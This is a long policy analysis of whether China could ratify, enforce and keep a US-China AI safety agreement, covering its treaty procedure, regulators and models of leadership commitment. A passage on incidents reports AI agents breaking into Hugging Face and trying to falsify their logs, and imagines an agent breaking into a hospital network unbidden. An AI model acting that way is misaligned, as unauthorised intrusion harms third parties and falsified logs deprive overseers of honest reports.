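Negotiators would also need to consider Hong Kong, since a company might move a training run there. China Justice Observer explains that when a treaty concerns diplomacy and defence, or by its nature must cover the whole country, the State Council notifies Hong Kong and Macau that the treaty applies to them. A compute cap might qualify on either ground, but naming Hong Kong in the text would be safer.

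The Paris Agreement on climate change shows how quickly this procedure can move. Governments adopted the agreement in December 2015. On 31 March 2016 Xi and Barack Obama jointly announced that their countries would sign it on 22 April and join as early as possible that year. Vice Premier Zhang Gaoli signed for China in New York, and on 3 September the NPC Standing Committee voted to ratify. The same day, in Hangzhou, Xi and Obama gave Ban Ki-moon, the UN Secretary-General, the documents by which their countries formally joined.

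Xi had announced China's intention to join five months before the legislators voted, and a ceremony with the American president took place on the day of the vote. The leadership had already made the decision, and the vote completed it. Officials would hardly have planned the events this way if they had thought the Standing Committee might refuse.

The Paris Agreement legally requires China to submit a climate plan every five years, report on its emissions, and give a year's notice before leaving. But each country chooses its own target, and the agreement does not legally require it to reach that target. An AI treaty that let each government set its own compute cap would probably be easy to ratify and comply with for the same reason.

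Obama joined the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote, and Trump later took the United States out twice. If an AI agreement took the form of a treaty under the US constitution, two-thirds of the senators voting would have to consent, so approval would be less certain in the United States than in China.

### Can only Xi bind China?

This is legally wrong. Chang counts more than 20,000 bilateral treaties since the People's Republic was founded, and as many as 64 documents from Xi's trip to France, Serbia and Hungary in May 2024 alone. No leader personally reviews each one. A minor agreement on AI, such as one to exchange testing methods, might need only a ministry's signature once the leadership had approved the general direction.

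A premier or foreign minister probably could not commit China to a burdensome limit on AI against Xi Jinping's wishes. Such a limit would affect security policy, the technology industry and probably the armed forces, and only Xi has authority over all three. This is an inference from the posts he holds, since there is no public record of how the leadership has argued about AI. Even if he agreed to a limit, ministries and companies would still have to carry it out.

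When Xi approves an agreement, officials who might have stalled have a reason to act, and the military receives the same instruction as the ministries. But he can also withdraw that instruction without having to tell a foreign government.

Under the 1990 law, a bilateral treaty has a Chinese text and a text in the other country's language, and both are equally authentic, so Washington and Beijing could not simply publish separate accounts, as they did in September. A treaty also binds the state rather than the leader who approved it, so Xi's successor would inherit the obligation unless China formally withdrew.

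It is more doubtful that ratification restrains the Party itself. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) calls Party leadership the "soul" of China's socialist rule of law and promises to apply it throughout the committee's legislative work. Zhao Leji, who chairs the committee, also serves with Xi on the Politburo Standing Committee. China Daily (2025) describes both men's roles in enacting ordinary laws. Zhao presided over the closing meeting in December 2025, and Xi signed six presidential orders to promulgate what the members had passed. KLRI's *중국조약체결절차법의주요내용*, a South Korean analysis, concludes that China appears to follow its ratification procedure, at least in form, but warns against expecting the NPC to behave like South Korea's parliament.

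The members have occasionally refused to go along. In April 1999 an amendment to the Highway Law that would have introduced a fuel tax fell one vote short in the Standing Committee, although they passed a revised version that October. But a fuel tax matters much less to the leadership than a treaty that the General Secretary has personally negotiated. The removal of presidential term limits in 2018 is a better guide to what happens when the leadership cares about the result. State media published the Party's proposal to amend the constitution on 25 February, and the full NPC approved it on 11 March with two votes against. That took two weeks, and the Party could get a vote to leave an AI treaty about as fast.

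Such a vote would still be public, and any notice period would give the United States time to respond before China's legal obligations ended. This offers modest protection against open withdrawal but none against a secret breach, which would not require a vote.

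## Who would have to carry out an AI safety agreement in China?

If Xi Jinping approved a limit on AI, about a dozen kinds of Chinese body would share the work of inspecting data centres, testing models and reporting accidents. These bodies answer to different leaders. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States, where officials with power over advanced models often lack the skill to judge them and the people who know how to test them have little power.

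The table lists the main Chinese bodies. Its third column is an inference from what each one controls.

| Body | What it controls | What it could promise | What it cannot deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Registration and safety review of public AI services | To refuse registration to a service that fails an agreed test | Limits on models that nobody offers to the public |
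| TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Technical standards and guidance on risk | Shared definitions and test methods | Compliance with its guidance |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning, computing infrastructure, coordination of AI policy | A common position among ministries | Expert judgement of a model's dangers |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial standards and testing bodies | Tests and standards for AI products | Control over the security services' use of AI |
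| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding, advice to leaders | Joint research on safety | Policing of companies |
| Foreign ministry | Diplomacy | Treaty wording, meetings, votes at the United Nations | Action by domestic regulators |
| Commerce ministry | Export controls, trade measures | Export licences and trade concessions | Safety rules for Chinese developers |
| Police and intelligence ministries | Cybercrime, network security, espionage | Joint work against criminals who use AI | Openness about China's own cyber operations |
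| Armed forces | Military AI and military data centres | Rules on human control, crisis calls | Compliance by civilian companies |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Nothing directly: it is a network of institutes | Expert exchanges | Government decisions |
| AI companies | Their models, staff and records | To test a model, or hold it back | The recall of a model that others have downloaded |
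| Local governments | Land, permits, subsidies | Local inspections, if Beijing orders them | Impartial treatment of a prized local company |

### The internet regulator and its standards

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) comes closest to being the country's AI regulator. It wrote and enforces most of China's binding AI rules, including those on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots, according to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*. Developers must register their public models with the CAC and test them before release. For years those tests mainly screened for content the Party would not want people to see. Over roughly the past two years, the CAC and the bodies under it have also begun to address dangers such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and badly behaved AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

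TC260 has gone furthest in naming these dangers. Version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework covers models that improve themselves, deceive their testers or break out of test environments. TC260 also asks developers to check safety during training. But the framework is only guidance, as the analyst Poe Zhao explained in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, and it gives outside evaluators no legal right to observe training.

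Guidance can become compulsory later. The CAC already backs its registration system with detailed technical standards, and Sheehan reports that TC260 is using version 2.0's list of risks to plan new standards. If the CAC required developers to pass a test for loss of control before registering a model, that would be better evidence of Chinese intentions than another framework.

The larger problem is that the binding rules, according to Zhao, depend on whether a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. If it does, regulators can inspect its training data and algorithms. A company may escape most of these rules if it trains a powerful model for its own use, or if it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, for others to download. A cap on training compute would therefore need new rules, because a company could break it long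 before it had a service to register.

The CAC is close to China's top leadership. Sheehan writes that Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, now chairs the Party commission above it. Xi used to hold that post, and some lists still include it among his positions. However, the CAC has little experience discussing technical rules with foreign officials, so Sheehan would have it run a working group on testing and let someone else lead the delegation.

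### Planners, industry officials and scientists

Sheehan would prefer the NDRC, China's economic planning agency, to lead. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Chinese leaders worried about how far they were behind the United States and apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. They never announced this. Sheehan has heard that an NDRC vice-chair runs a working group to do it, but he could not confirm this. The clearest public sign of the NDRC's role is that it has been listed second on important AI rules since mid-2023.

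Asia Society is more doubtful, because the NDRC is not mainly a technical agency and deals more with data centres and industrial policy than with the safety of advanced models. The two assessments are compatible, since the NDRC may be able to get quarrelling ministries to agree on a position but would need someone else to tell it whether a model was dangerous. Its role in planning computing infrastructure might be more useful, because an agreement that limited large training runs would need an agency that knew where the big data centres were.

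The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has more of the technical staff. It co-signs the CAC's AI rules, and its research academy, CAICT, tests models. It also guides the industry alliance that published the 2024 company pledge, so it could press the signatories to explain what they have done since.

The Ministry of Science and Technology has a smaller role in regulation than it once did. It led the early push for compulsory ethics reviews of sensitive research, but the industry ministry took the lead on the final rules in 2025. It now matters mainly as an adviser to the leadership, because since 2023 it has served as the office of the Party's science and technology commission. Sheehan thinks it should be one of the main contacts for American officials who want to warn Chinese leaders that AI might soon speed up its own development. The ministry could pass on the warning, but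 stopping a company would be up to another body.

### Police, spies and soldiers

The Ministry of Public Security runs the police and enforces security rules for company networks. It could plausibly promise to help catch criminals who use AI. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries' work against telecom and online fraud had produced good results, so such a promise would build on existing cooperation.

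The Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, is a harder case. Sheehan notes that it also takes part in testing AI for cyber vulnerabilities. Its staff may know more about what a dangerous model can do to a network than the diplomats who would have to discuss it. But the ministry also has good reason to keep quiet, since a frank account of an AI incident might reveal a flaw that Chinese hackers use. The US National Security Agency, which attacks and defends networks, would have the same reason to keep quiet.

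None of these ministries can make the military comply. Asia Society reports that since 2018 the Central Military Commission has run small teams that look for useful commercial technology in cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an. If a safety agreement led a company to shelve a powerful model, one of these teams might still be interested in it.

Bessent is also an odd messenger for the agreement on military decisions that he described in November. As treasury secretary, he usually deals with Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles trade and finance and commands no troops. According to Reuters, Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement, but no Chinese officer has publicly accepted it.

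### A safety institute without its own staff

Britain and the United States each set up a government institute to test advanced AI. China's counterpart, CnAISDA, appeared at a summit in Paris in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found no sign that CnAISDA had its own researchers or budget. The British institute had more than 100 staff and a budget of £50 million a year. CnAISDA's phone number and address belonged to Tsinghua University, and its website seemed to exist only in English.

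Diplomacy was part of the reason China set up CnAISDA. In 2024 the Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes. Sheehan writes that foreign contacts told China it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Chinese agencies then competed to control the institute, and the government settled on an association of existing bodies. Sheehan and others heard that it comes under the NDRC, though it is not formally part of the government.

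CnAISDA does not test models itself, but several of its members do, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It also gives a platform to people who take the danger of AI seriously. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humanity would "be eliminated" if it did nothing about AI. CnAISDA could usefully compare test methods with foreign institutes, although the US government has put one CnAISDA member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on a trade blacklist.

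Chinese officials also have trouble finding a dependable American counterpart. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a real agency, and the leading American companies let it evaluate their models, but it can't stop them from releasing one. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the center's new head four days into the job, according to Asia Society.

### Companies and local officials

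The companies know the most about their own models, so Beijing would depend on them for information, which they don't always provide willingly. When the National Data Administration, which is under the NDRC, tried to inventory company data, firms reportedly resisted because the data was commercially valuable. Records of a failed safety test could be just as sensitive.

Financial pressure on competing companies could help or hurt an agreement. Zhao points out that a company that must show growth to raise money has a reason to release products sooner, while one that can't pay for enough computing power may postpone training. The main concern is a company with a good model and impatient investors.

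Much of the everyday enforcement would fall to local officials, who want investment and successful companies. The AI company iFlytek is a source of pride for Anhui province, and Guizhou has built much of its growth plan around data centres. Officials there would be reluctant to report a breach that could close a data centre. Local officials and companies have evaded national rules before. In 2016 environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into air monitors to improve the readings, and factories in eastern China secretly produced the banned gas CFC-11. Beijing sent its own inspection teams to deal with pollution, and it would probably need to do something similar for data centres.

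### From Geneva to New York

China has used two very different teams for its official AI talks with the United States. In Geneva on 14 May 2024, the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led a delegation that included officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission, the science and industry ministries and the Central Foreign Affairs Commission. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side.

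Most of the civilian bodies that would have had to carry out an agreement therefore attended the talks, but the two governments mainly exchanged complaints. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reported that the Americans raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others, and the Chinese protested against "restrictions and pressure".

The Geneva talks did not continue under Trump. Asia Society blames the generalist diplomats who ran them, and concludes that a leader's approval without the right institutions produces "a channel, not a process". That explanation may give too much weight to staffing. Trump rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025, so the talks might have ended even if engineers had run them.

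The next round looked more like a trade negotiation. On 20 September 2026, He Lifeng met Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the AI discussion in one sentence and named no AI regulator. Global Times reported that the commerce ministry counted the session as both the first AI dialogue and part of the trade talks.

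Other officials described the arrangement differently. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that the US administration had scheduled the "inaugural" talks for November, so the administration apparently did not count the New York session. On 28 September the Chinese foreign ministry referred to an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI and other channels" and did not mention trade, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The ministry also called the United Nations the main channel for governing AI worldwide. It is still unclear whether the trade officials will remain in charge of the dialogue.

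### What the trade channel gains and loses

The biggest gain is the involvement of He Lifeng, who has far more influence in Beijing than the head of a foreign ministry department. He sits on the Politburo and runs the office of the Party's main economic commission. He also led the NDRC until the early 2020s, and his protégé runs it now. Before the New York talks, Sheehan had suggested him as the natural counterpart to Bessent, and the two already meet regularly.

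Trade officials can also offer concessions, while a team of safety experts would have nothing comparable to offer. If a limit on AI would hurt China more than the United States, Washington could compensate with lower tariffs or easier access to chips. Fearon's work implies that lopsided deals are harder to enforce, so this compensation could make a promise more credible.

But a promise that China makes in exchange for a tariff cut may not outlast the cut. New disputes also keep arising. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, Global Times reported. The summit went ahead, but a worse dispute could give either government a reason to cancel an AI meeting unrelated to chips.

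Moving the talks elsewhere would not remove this danger, because the dispute over chips will probably come up wherever the two governments discuss AI. Diplomats were in charge of the Geneva talks, and China complained about American restrictions there too.

The more serious problem is that the trade negotiators lack expertise in AI. He Lifeng's portfolio does not include the CAC, the intelligence service or the armed forces. The commerce ministry can grant or refuse an export licence, but higher-ranking bodies such as the NDRC can step in on sensitive cases. Bessent's small staff must likewise coordinate agencies that know much more about AI than it does. The two negotiators could agree to report dangerous incidents and find afterwards that neither knew which incidents their own experts considered dangerous.

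Sheehan proposes a mixed delegation. He Lifeng would sit opposite Bessent, the NDRC or the foreign ministry's arms control department would lead the officials, and the CAC would handle testing. The arms control department has coordinated the ministry's AI work since the Geneva talks and has a "coordinator for AI affairs". Sheehan concedes that the people best placed to talk to Americans often lack real power in the Chinese system, while those with power often don't want to talk. A mixed delegation would ease this problem, but it would leave out the armed forces.

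### When an AI agent breaks into a hospital

Suppose a Chinese company sends an AI agent to collect medical research online. Although nobody told it to attack anything, the agent finds a weak point in an American hospital's network, breaks in and shuts down the system that schedules operations.

Similar incidents have already happened with American AI. VOA reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to falsify their logs. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that the two governments would probably want to discuss incidents such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

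A warning would have to travel roughly as follows. The words in italics show what public rule or office exists for each step.

1. The company notices. This may take time even if it is honest. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 put a week between the end of the Hugging Face attack and the company's discovery that its own agents had probably carried it out. If another firm had downloaded the Chinese model and was running it, the developer might never find out. *Guidance only: TC260's guides on AI agents are not mandatory.*
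2. The company tells the authorities. China has general rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, but they may not cover harm that a company's agent does to someone else's network abroad. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that make major AI companies report serious incidents. *General rules of uncertain reach; no dedicated AI system announced.*
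3. Officials investigate. The CAC could call on CNCERT, the national computer emergency team. The police might open a case, and the intelligence service might want to study the flaw the agent found. *No named lead agency.*
4. Someone decides whether the incident is serious enough to report. Triolo suggested that an agent's unauthorised access to a website in either country could be enough. Chan expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm. If the agent had broken in and damaged nothing, it might pass the first test and fail the second. *No public threshold.*
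5. The report goes up to the leadership, probably from the CAC to Cai Qi and then to Xi. Party rules require officials to seek instructions on major matters, and a possible crisis with Washington would surely count. *A general Party rule, but no published deadline for AI incidents.*
6. Leaders approve a message. The foreign ministry might want to warn Washington quickly, while security officials might want to wait until they knew how much the message would reveal. The company could not simply send its records to American police, because China's Data Security Law requires official approval for that. *No office named to settle the disagreement or release the information.*
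7. The message reaches Washington through the AI incident channel. *No named office on either side.*

Officials could skip some of these steps. He Lifeng could call Bessent, or CNCERT could contact its American counterpart. But He Lifeng would first have to know about the incident, and a technician at CNCERT might not dare to tell a foreign government anything the leadership had not approved.

The delay matters because the hospital would know about the break-in at once. American investigators might trace it to a server in China and suspect the Chinese government of a deliberate attack. A Chinese warning within hours could calm them, but a warning a week later, after the US government had publicly accused China, would sound like an excuse.

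Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, said the news should reach both leaders quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. It is less clear whether an incident at a hospital should. Without a threshold, an official has to guess which cases to send to Xi. He will look foolish if he sends every minor break-in, and he may lose his job if he holds back a serious one.

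### Does a regulator need independence?

A common objection to relying on China is that its regulators can't stand up to the Party, powerful companies or local leaders. The history of its chatbot rules supports this. The CAC published a strict draft in April 2023, when Chinese leaders were growing anxious about the economy and the American lead in AI. The final version, published three months later, was less restrictive and gave development and safety equal emphasis, as Singer and colleagues recount. A safety rule that threatened China's position in AI could be weakened in the same way.

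Chinese regulators can act quickly when they have central backing. Didi, a ride-hailing company, listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021. Four days later the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) ordered app stores in China to remove Didi's app, and the following year it fined the company about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion). Few Western regulators could have moved so quickly against such a large company. If Xi wanted a dangerous AI service taken offline, the CAC could probably do it within days.

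The Didi case also shows the limits of this argument. The app returned to app stores in January 2023, when Beijing was trying to revive growth. Enforcement was harsh while it was a priority for the leadership and eased when those priorities changed. An AI agreement would need steady inspections even in years when nothing had gone wrong and leaders had other priorities.

Some of the work may not require an independent regulator. China's nuclear safety regulator is part of a government ministry, yet it has a fairly good reputation because it has skilled staff and works with international inspectors. An AI regulator with similar skills and Xi's support could keep private companies within a limit, perhaps more reliably than an independent agency that lacked the power to close a data centre.

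The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) could not do much about a breach that the leadership had approved. If Xi authorised a secret training run in a military data centre, the CAC would have no safe way to tell anyone abroad. The United States might also hide a project from its own regulators, but an American official would have more ways to expose it, through Congress, the courts and the press.

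## How do leader-focused, state-level and institutional models explain Chinese commitments?

If a Chinese data centre broke an agreed limit on AI training, other governments would have to work out why. Xi Jinping might have ordered the breach. Perhaps any Chinese leader would have ordered it, because the limit no longer suited the country. Or a company and a friendly local official might have ignored Beijing's instructions. Political scientists have a model for each explanation, and each model implies a different future for the agreement after Xi.

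No government has yet kept or broken a serious agreement to limit AI, so the evidence comes from alliances, trade, military crises and votes at the United Nations.

### The leader-focused model

In a leader-focused model, a promise holds while the leader wants to keep it, can make others obey it and expects to stay in office long enough to benefit from it.

In *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* (2005), McGillivray and Smith extend their idea of punishing the leader who cheated. In this version of the game, leaders choose how much to cooperate, and each sees the other's choice imperfectly. Citizens remove a leader caught cheating only if they would lose less by doing so than they would gain from restored cooperation.

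Suppose, for illustration, that cooperation is worth 1 a year to the citizens, and they count next year's benefits at 90% of this year's. All future cooperation is then worth 9 to them. To preserve it, they would accept a loss of 2 from voting a leader out, but not a loss of 30 from an uprising. In China, the people with any realistic chance of removing a General Secretary are senior Party figures and generals, who could lose their freedom if they tried and failed. The threat of removal therefore probably does little to make Xi keep his word.

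American presidents have often said that their quarrel is with a leader and not his country. Smith (1999) quotes Bill Clinton's assurance, on the day NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, that "we have no quarrel with the people". *Punishing the Prince* (McGillivray and Smith 2008) cites similar language from George W. Bush about Iraq. Washington has not made this distinction with China on AI. Its chip controls have lasted through changes of American president and apply to Chinese buyers regardless of who governs in Beijing. If Chinese elites expect the controls to continue under Xi's successor, they cannot expect to escape them by replacing him.

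The best-known leader-focused account of today's China comes from Susan Shirk, a political scientist and former US State Department official. In *China in Xi's "New Era"* (2018), she described a return to personal rule, pointing to the end of presidential term limits and Xi's failure to promote a successor. Her book *Overreach* (2022) explains how personal rule can distort policy: officials compete to show loyalty, so they take the leader's wishes further than he intended and hesitate to bring him bad news. If Xi cared about an AI limit, officials might therefore enforce it energetically but overstate compliance in their reports.

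Jost and Mattingly (2025), in *After Xi*, also treat Xi as the defining figure in Chinese politics since 2012. They say he remade the Party elite through purges, reorganised the military and pursued a more forceful foreign policy. They call succession "a moment of peril" for any authoritarian government, and that peril would extend to the government's promises abroad.

Evidence from other countries gives the leader-focused model some support. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States* (McGillivray and Smith, 2004) examined trade between pairs of countries and compared governments by the size of their "winning coalition", the group whose support a leader needs to stay in power. After a change of leader, trade fell where the coalition was small, as in autocracies, but remained fairly constant where it was large, as in democracies.

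China is among the small-coalition states, and because the study tracks leaders rather than parties, its result could apply even when a successor comes from the same party. But the result is an average across very different autocracies, and a coup may disrupt trade in ways that a planned Party handover would not. China has changed its top leader only a handful of times since 1949, too few for data on China alone to show whether the result holds there.

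A critic of the leader-focused model could argue that Xi is not the cause of policies that had powerful supporters before him. *Chinese Politics Since Hu Jintao and the Origin of Xi Jinping's Strongman* (2023) traces Xi's personal rule to a "line struggle" between conservatives and reformers, each claiming to represent the correct Party line. In this account, the struggle began in the 1980s and entered a new phase under Hu Jintao, who led the Party from 2002 to 2012. If conservatives brought Xi to power and share his views, removing him might change little.

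Shirk partly accepts this point in her book, which dates China's overreach to Hu's years, but she argues that Xi made the problem worse by removing people who might have restrained him. That seems fair, since a faction may explain why a man like Xi rose to the top without explaining each choice he made afterwards, especially once he had grown too strong for the faction to control.

In the leader-focused model, an AI agreement would need Xi's personal approval, and his successor would decide afresh whether to honor it. The successor might keep the agreement to gain American goodwill, or drop it to prove that he was no weaker than Xi.

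### The state-level model

A state-level model treats China as one actor whose interests last longer than any leader. Whoever governs has to deal with American power, China's need for growth and the Party's determination to stay in charge. China keeps a promise as long as doing so serves those interests better than breaking it. In the repeated game, the weight given to future payoffs therefore depends on the country's patience instead of the leader's chances of staying in office.

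The Asan Forum's *What's Past Is Prologue*, an essay written in 2021, makes this case for China. It argues that Beijing changed course in about 2006–07, under Hu, and that Xi intensified a strategy he had inherited. Several pieces of evidence predate his rule:

- In January 2006 the government published a long-term science plan to make China a leader in innovation by 2020 and reduce its reliance on foreign technology.
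- That December it announced that the state should keep "absolute control" of industries vital to national security.
- Research by Andrew Chubb found that China became more assertive in its maritime disputes from 2007.
- In 2009 Hu called for China to be more active abroad, shifting away from Deng Xiaoping's advice to keep a low profile.

The essay suggests that Xi's agreement with this consensus may have helped him become leader. This seriously challenges the leader-focused model, because if the Party promotes people who already share its main assumptions, a new leader's views won't be much of a surprise. According to the essay, Xi's successors will probably stay on the same path unless those assumptions change radically. They will have little reason to abandon the strategy if it appears to work.

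If China's interests stay steady across leaders, it is easier to predict whether the country will keep an AI agreement. But one of its steadiest interests has been to catch up with the West in technology, so a limit that froze an American lead could tempt any Chinese leader to cheat.

Some of the cross-national evidence also points to conditions that outlast individual leaders. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that states honoured their alliance commitments in war about 75% of the time. Changes in a state's power since it signed the alliance helped predict violations, which fits the state-level model, and so did changes in how it made policy, which fits the institutional model better. China is both a major power and a nondemocracy, and both kinds of state were more likely to break their commitments.

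The 75% figure is not an estimate of the chance that China would keep an AI agreement. Governments tend to sign alliances they already expect to honour, so the high success rate may partly reflect which promises they choose to make. Sending troops to help an ally is also very different from leaving a data centre idle. And because the figure covers alliances in general, it does not isolate the effect of a change in party leader.

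*Country or leader?* looks more directly at changes of leader, using votes in the UN General Assembly. After a change, countries sided with the United States more often in the votes that Washington considered "key", but their other votes, which the study treats as a guide to a state's own preferences, changed little. By analogy, a new Chinese leader might adopt a friendlier tone towards Washington while wanting much the same things from AI. The analogy is loose because many of the countries that moved closer to the United States probably needed its help more than China does.

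Other research on UN voting finds a larger role for leaders. According to Old Dominion University, Bryan Rooney and a co-author studied whether external conditions limit a new leader's ability to change foreign policy, and found that changes of leader affected UN votes across a wide range of those conditions. If outside pressures dictated what governments did, new leaders should have made much less difference in countries under heavy pressure.

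China's lasting interest in AI safety is also hard to identify. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group on Chinese media and politics, argues that Beijing sees AI mainly as a way to raise its international standing. He points out that the government's 2017 AI plan treated higher status as the technology's main benefit, ahead of security and growth. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI could have a "lead goose effect", referring to the bird that sets the course for the flock.

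We can't predict from a desire for status whether China would keep a promise, because Beijing might break a limit to build the best AI system or observe it to look like a responsible power. Colville quotes an official commentary expressing hope that a Chinese AI safety framework would win foreign trust and help Chinese AI expand abroad. The 2017 plan and the 2018 speech both date from Xi's time in power, so they are weak evidence that a successor would want the same things.

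A state-level theorist can answer that the model can help identify what would make a deal harder for any Chinese government to keep, without predicting every decision. Examples include a sudden technical breakthrough or new American restrictions that made the bargain look unfair. But unless the theorist names such conditions in advance, almost any behaviour could be explained as serving the national interest.

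If the model is right, the terms of an AI agreement matter more than which leader signs it. A deal that gives China a continuing benefit should survive a succession, but one that China signed because it was behind might fail once it caught up, even if Xi were still in charge.

### The institutional model

In an institutional model, rules, Party bodies, ministries and bargains among senior politicians shape what China promises, so the country does not act as a single decision-maker. Many people then have to carry out a commitment, and it lasts if enough of them have a reason to keep it working.

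Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg's *Policy Making in China* (1988) examines energy policy through offshore oil, coal from Shanxi province and the proposed Three Gorges Dam. Ministries and provinces of equal rank could not give one another orders, so a project needed agreement from many of them and could stall for years. Scholars came to call this arrangement "fragmented authoritarianism". A limit on AI could face the same problem, because many bodies would have to enforce it.

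Institutions might also make a change of leader less risky. In *Authoritarian Resilience* (2003), Andrew Nathan argued that the Party had developed accepted norms for succession, promoted officials more on merit and given its institutions more distinct roles. Jiang Zemin had just handed the Party leadership to Hu Jintao without a purge or a coup. If such handovers became normal, a foreign government could expect the next leader to inherit a working system and most of its commitments.

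Two later books cast doubt on this. Joseph Fewsmith's *Rethinking Chinese Politics* (2021) argues that the succession rules were never as firm as they looked, and that leaders strengthened their position by placing allies in important posts. Joseph Torigian's *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022) finds that personal prestige, damaging information about rivals and control of soldiers and police mattered more than formal votes or policy debates in the struggles after the deaths of Stalin and Mao.

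Events have supported the sceptics. Xi obtained a third term as General Secretary in 2022 and promoted no obvious successor. Nathan described a real and peaceful handover of power, but a single case could not show that the next strong leader would follow the same rules.

Dimitrov (2024), in *The Adaptability of the Chinese Communist Party*, argues that the Party has survived by continually adapting, most recently by learning from the 1989 Tiananmen protests and the collapse of communism in Europe. Such a party may keep power for a very long time while discarding policies that no longer help it, so its durability is poor evidence that it will keep a commitment on AI safety.

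Tyler Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) is about the information leaders receive before they act. In the best arrangement he describes, foreign-policy agencies have access to the leader and can see and challenge one another's reports. In others, the agencies work in isolation from one another or the leader largely shuts them out. Leaders who fear their own officials have a reason to keep them apart, but leaders who do so get worse information and make more mistakes in crises.

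If the Chinese military hid a forbidden training project from the civilian agencies, and those agencies could not question its reports, Xi might believe he was telling the truth when he denied American accusations about it. Joe Biden claimed in 2023 that Xi had not known about the Chinese balloon that drifted across the United States that winter. Foreign governments usually cannot tell whether a leader is uninformed or lying, and they may respond the same way to both.

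#### What happens when the leader's supporters change

The most relevant cross-national research is about whom a new leader depends on for support. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) covers bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001. It examines whether states that abandoned an alliance before its scheduled end had recently come under a leader backed by different domestic groups.

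Such changes in supporters were associated with early abandonment of alliances in nondemocracies, but in democracies they had no effect on the chance that an alliance would end early. The finding runs against a fear that Leeds described to Rice University's *New Rice book*. People have worried for centuries that democracies might be at a disadvantage in foreign policy, and frequent changes of leader are an obvious reason.

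The study covers open decisions to end an alliance, which are easier to observe than secret cheating. It doesn't measure how often governments secretly broke an agreement while staying in it, which would be a more likely danger with AI.

*Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (Mattes, Leeds and Carroll, 2015) applied the same idea to the UN General Assembly. It combined a new measure of countries' voting patterns with data on changes in leaders' supporters, and found that votes shifted when new leaders depended on different groups than their predecessors, especially in nondemocracies. Because these votes are easier to change than treaties, the result may be a closer guide to China's existing AI promises, which are all political commitments.

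Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, extended the work to four areas of policy. Democracies were more consistent than nondemocracies in alliances, UN votes and economic sanctions. In trade, both were more likely to change policy when a leader with different supporters took over. McGillivray and Smith had found democratic trade fairly stable, but they studied leadership changes in general, while Leeds and Mattes studied changes in the leader's supporters.

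These are averages. After two American withdrawals from the Paris Agreement, a Chinese negotiator would be unwise to treat American democracy as a guarantee.

The definition of a change in supporters is crucial for China because it determines whether a handover within the Communist Party counts as one. The Quality of Government Institute's *Change in Source of Leader Support* describes the dataset that Leeds and Mattes compiled for this research, which covers countries with more than 500,000 people from 1919 to 2018. The dataset distinguishes new leaders who rely on essentially the same social groups as their predecessors from those who depend on different ones. A handover between two Communist Party leaders would normally seem to count as no change in supporters.

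The finding about nondemocracies is, if anything, mildly encouraging about whether China would keep an AI agreement after Xi. The added risk came when leaders with different supporters took power, and a successor from the same party might keep Xi's supporters. But even a successor from the same party could purge Xi's allies and rely on different generals, officials and business interests. That change could resemble the ones in the study even if the dataset's categories did not capture it.

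An agreement that China had signed but not yet ratified might be more vulnerable to a change of leader. Bohmelt (2019), in *International Treaty Ratification and Leader Turnover*, argues that ratification is less likely when a new leader has different supporters from the previous one, even if the previous leader probably favoured the treaty. This applies to a Chinese handover only if the successor's supporters differ in this way.

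#### Can institutions still matter under Xi?

One objection to the institutional model is that Xi has weakened the rules that were supposed to restrain him. If he can stay in office past the expected date and purge senior officers, a ministry seems unlikely to stop him from breaking an AI agreement.

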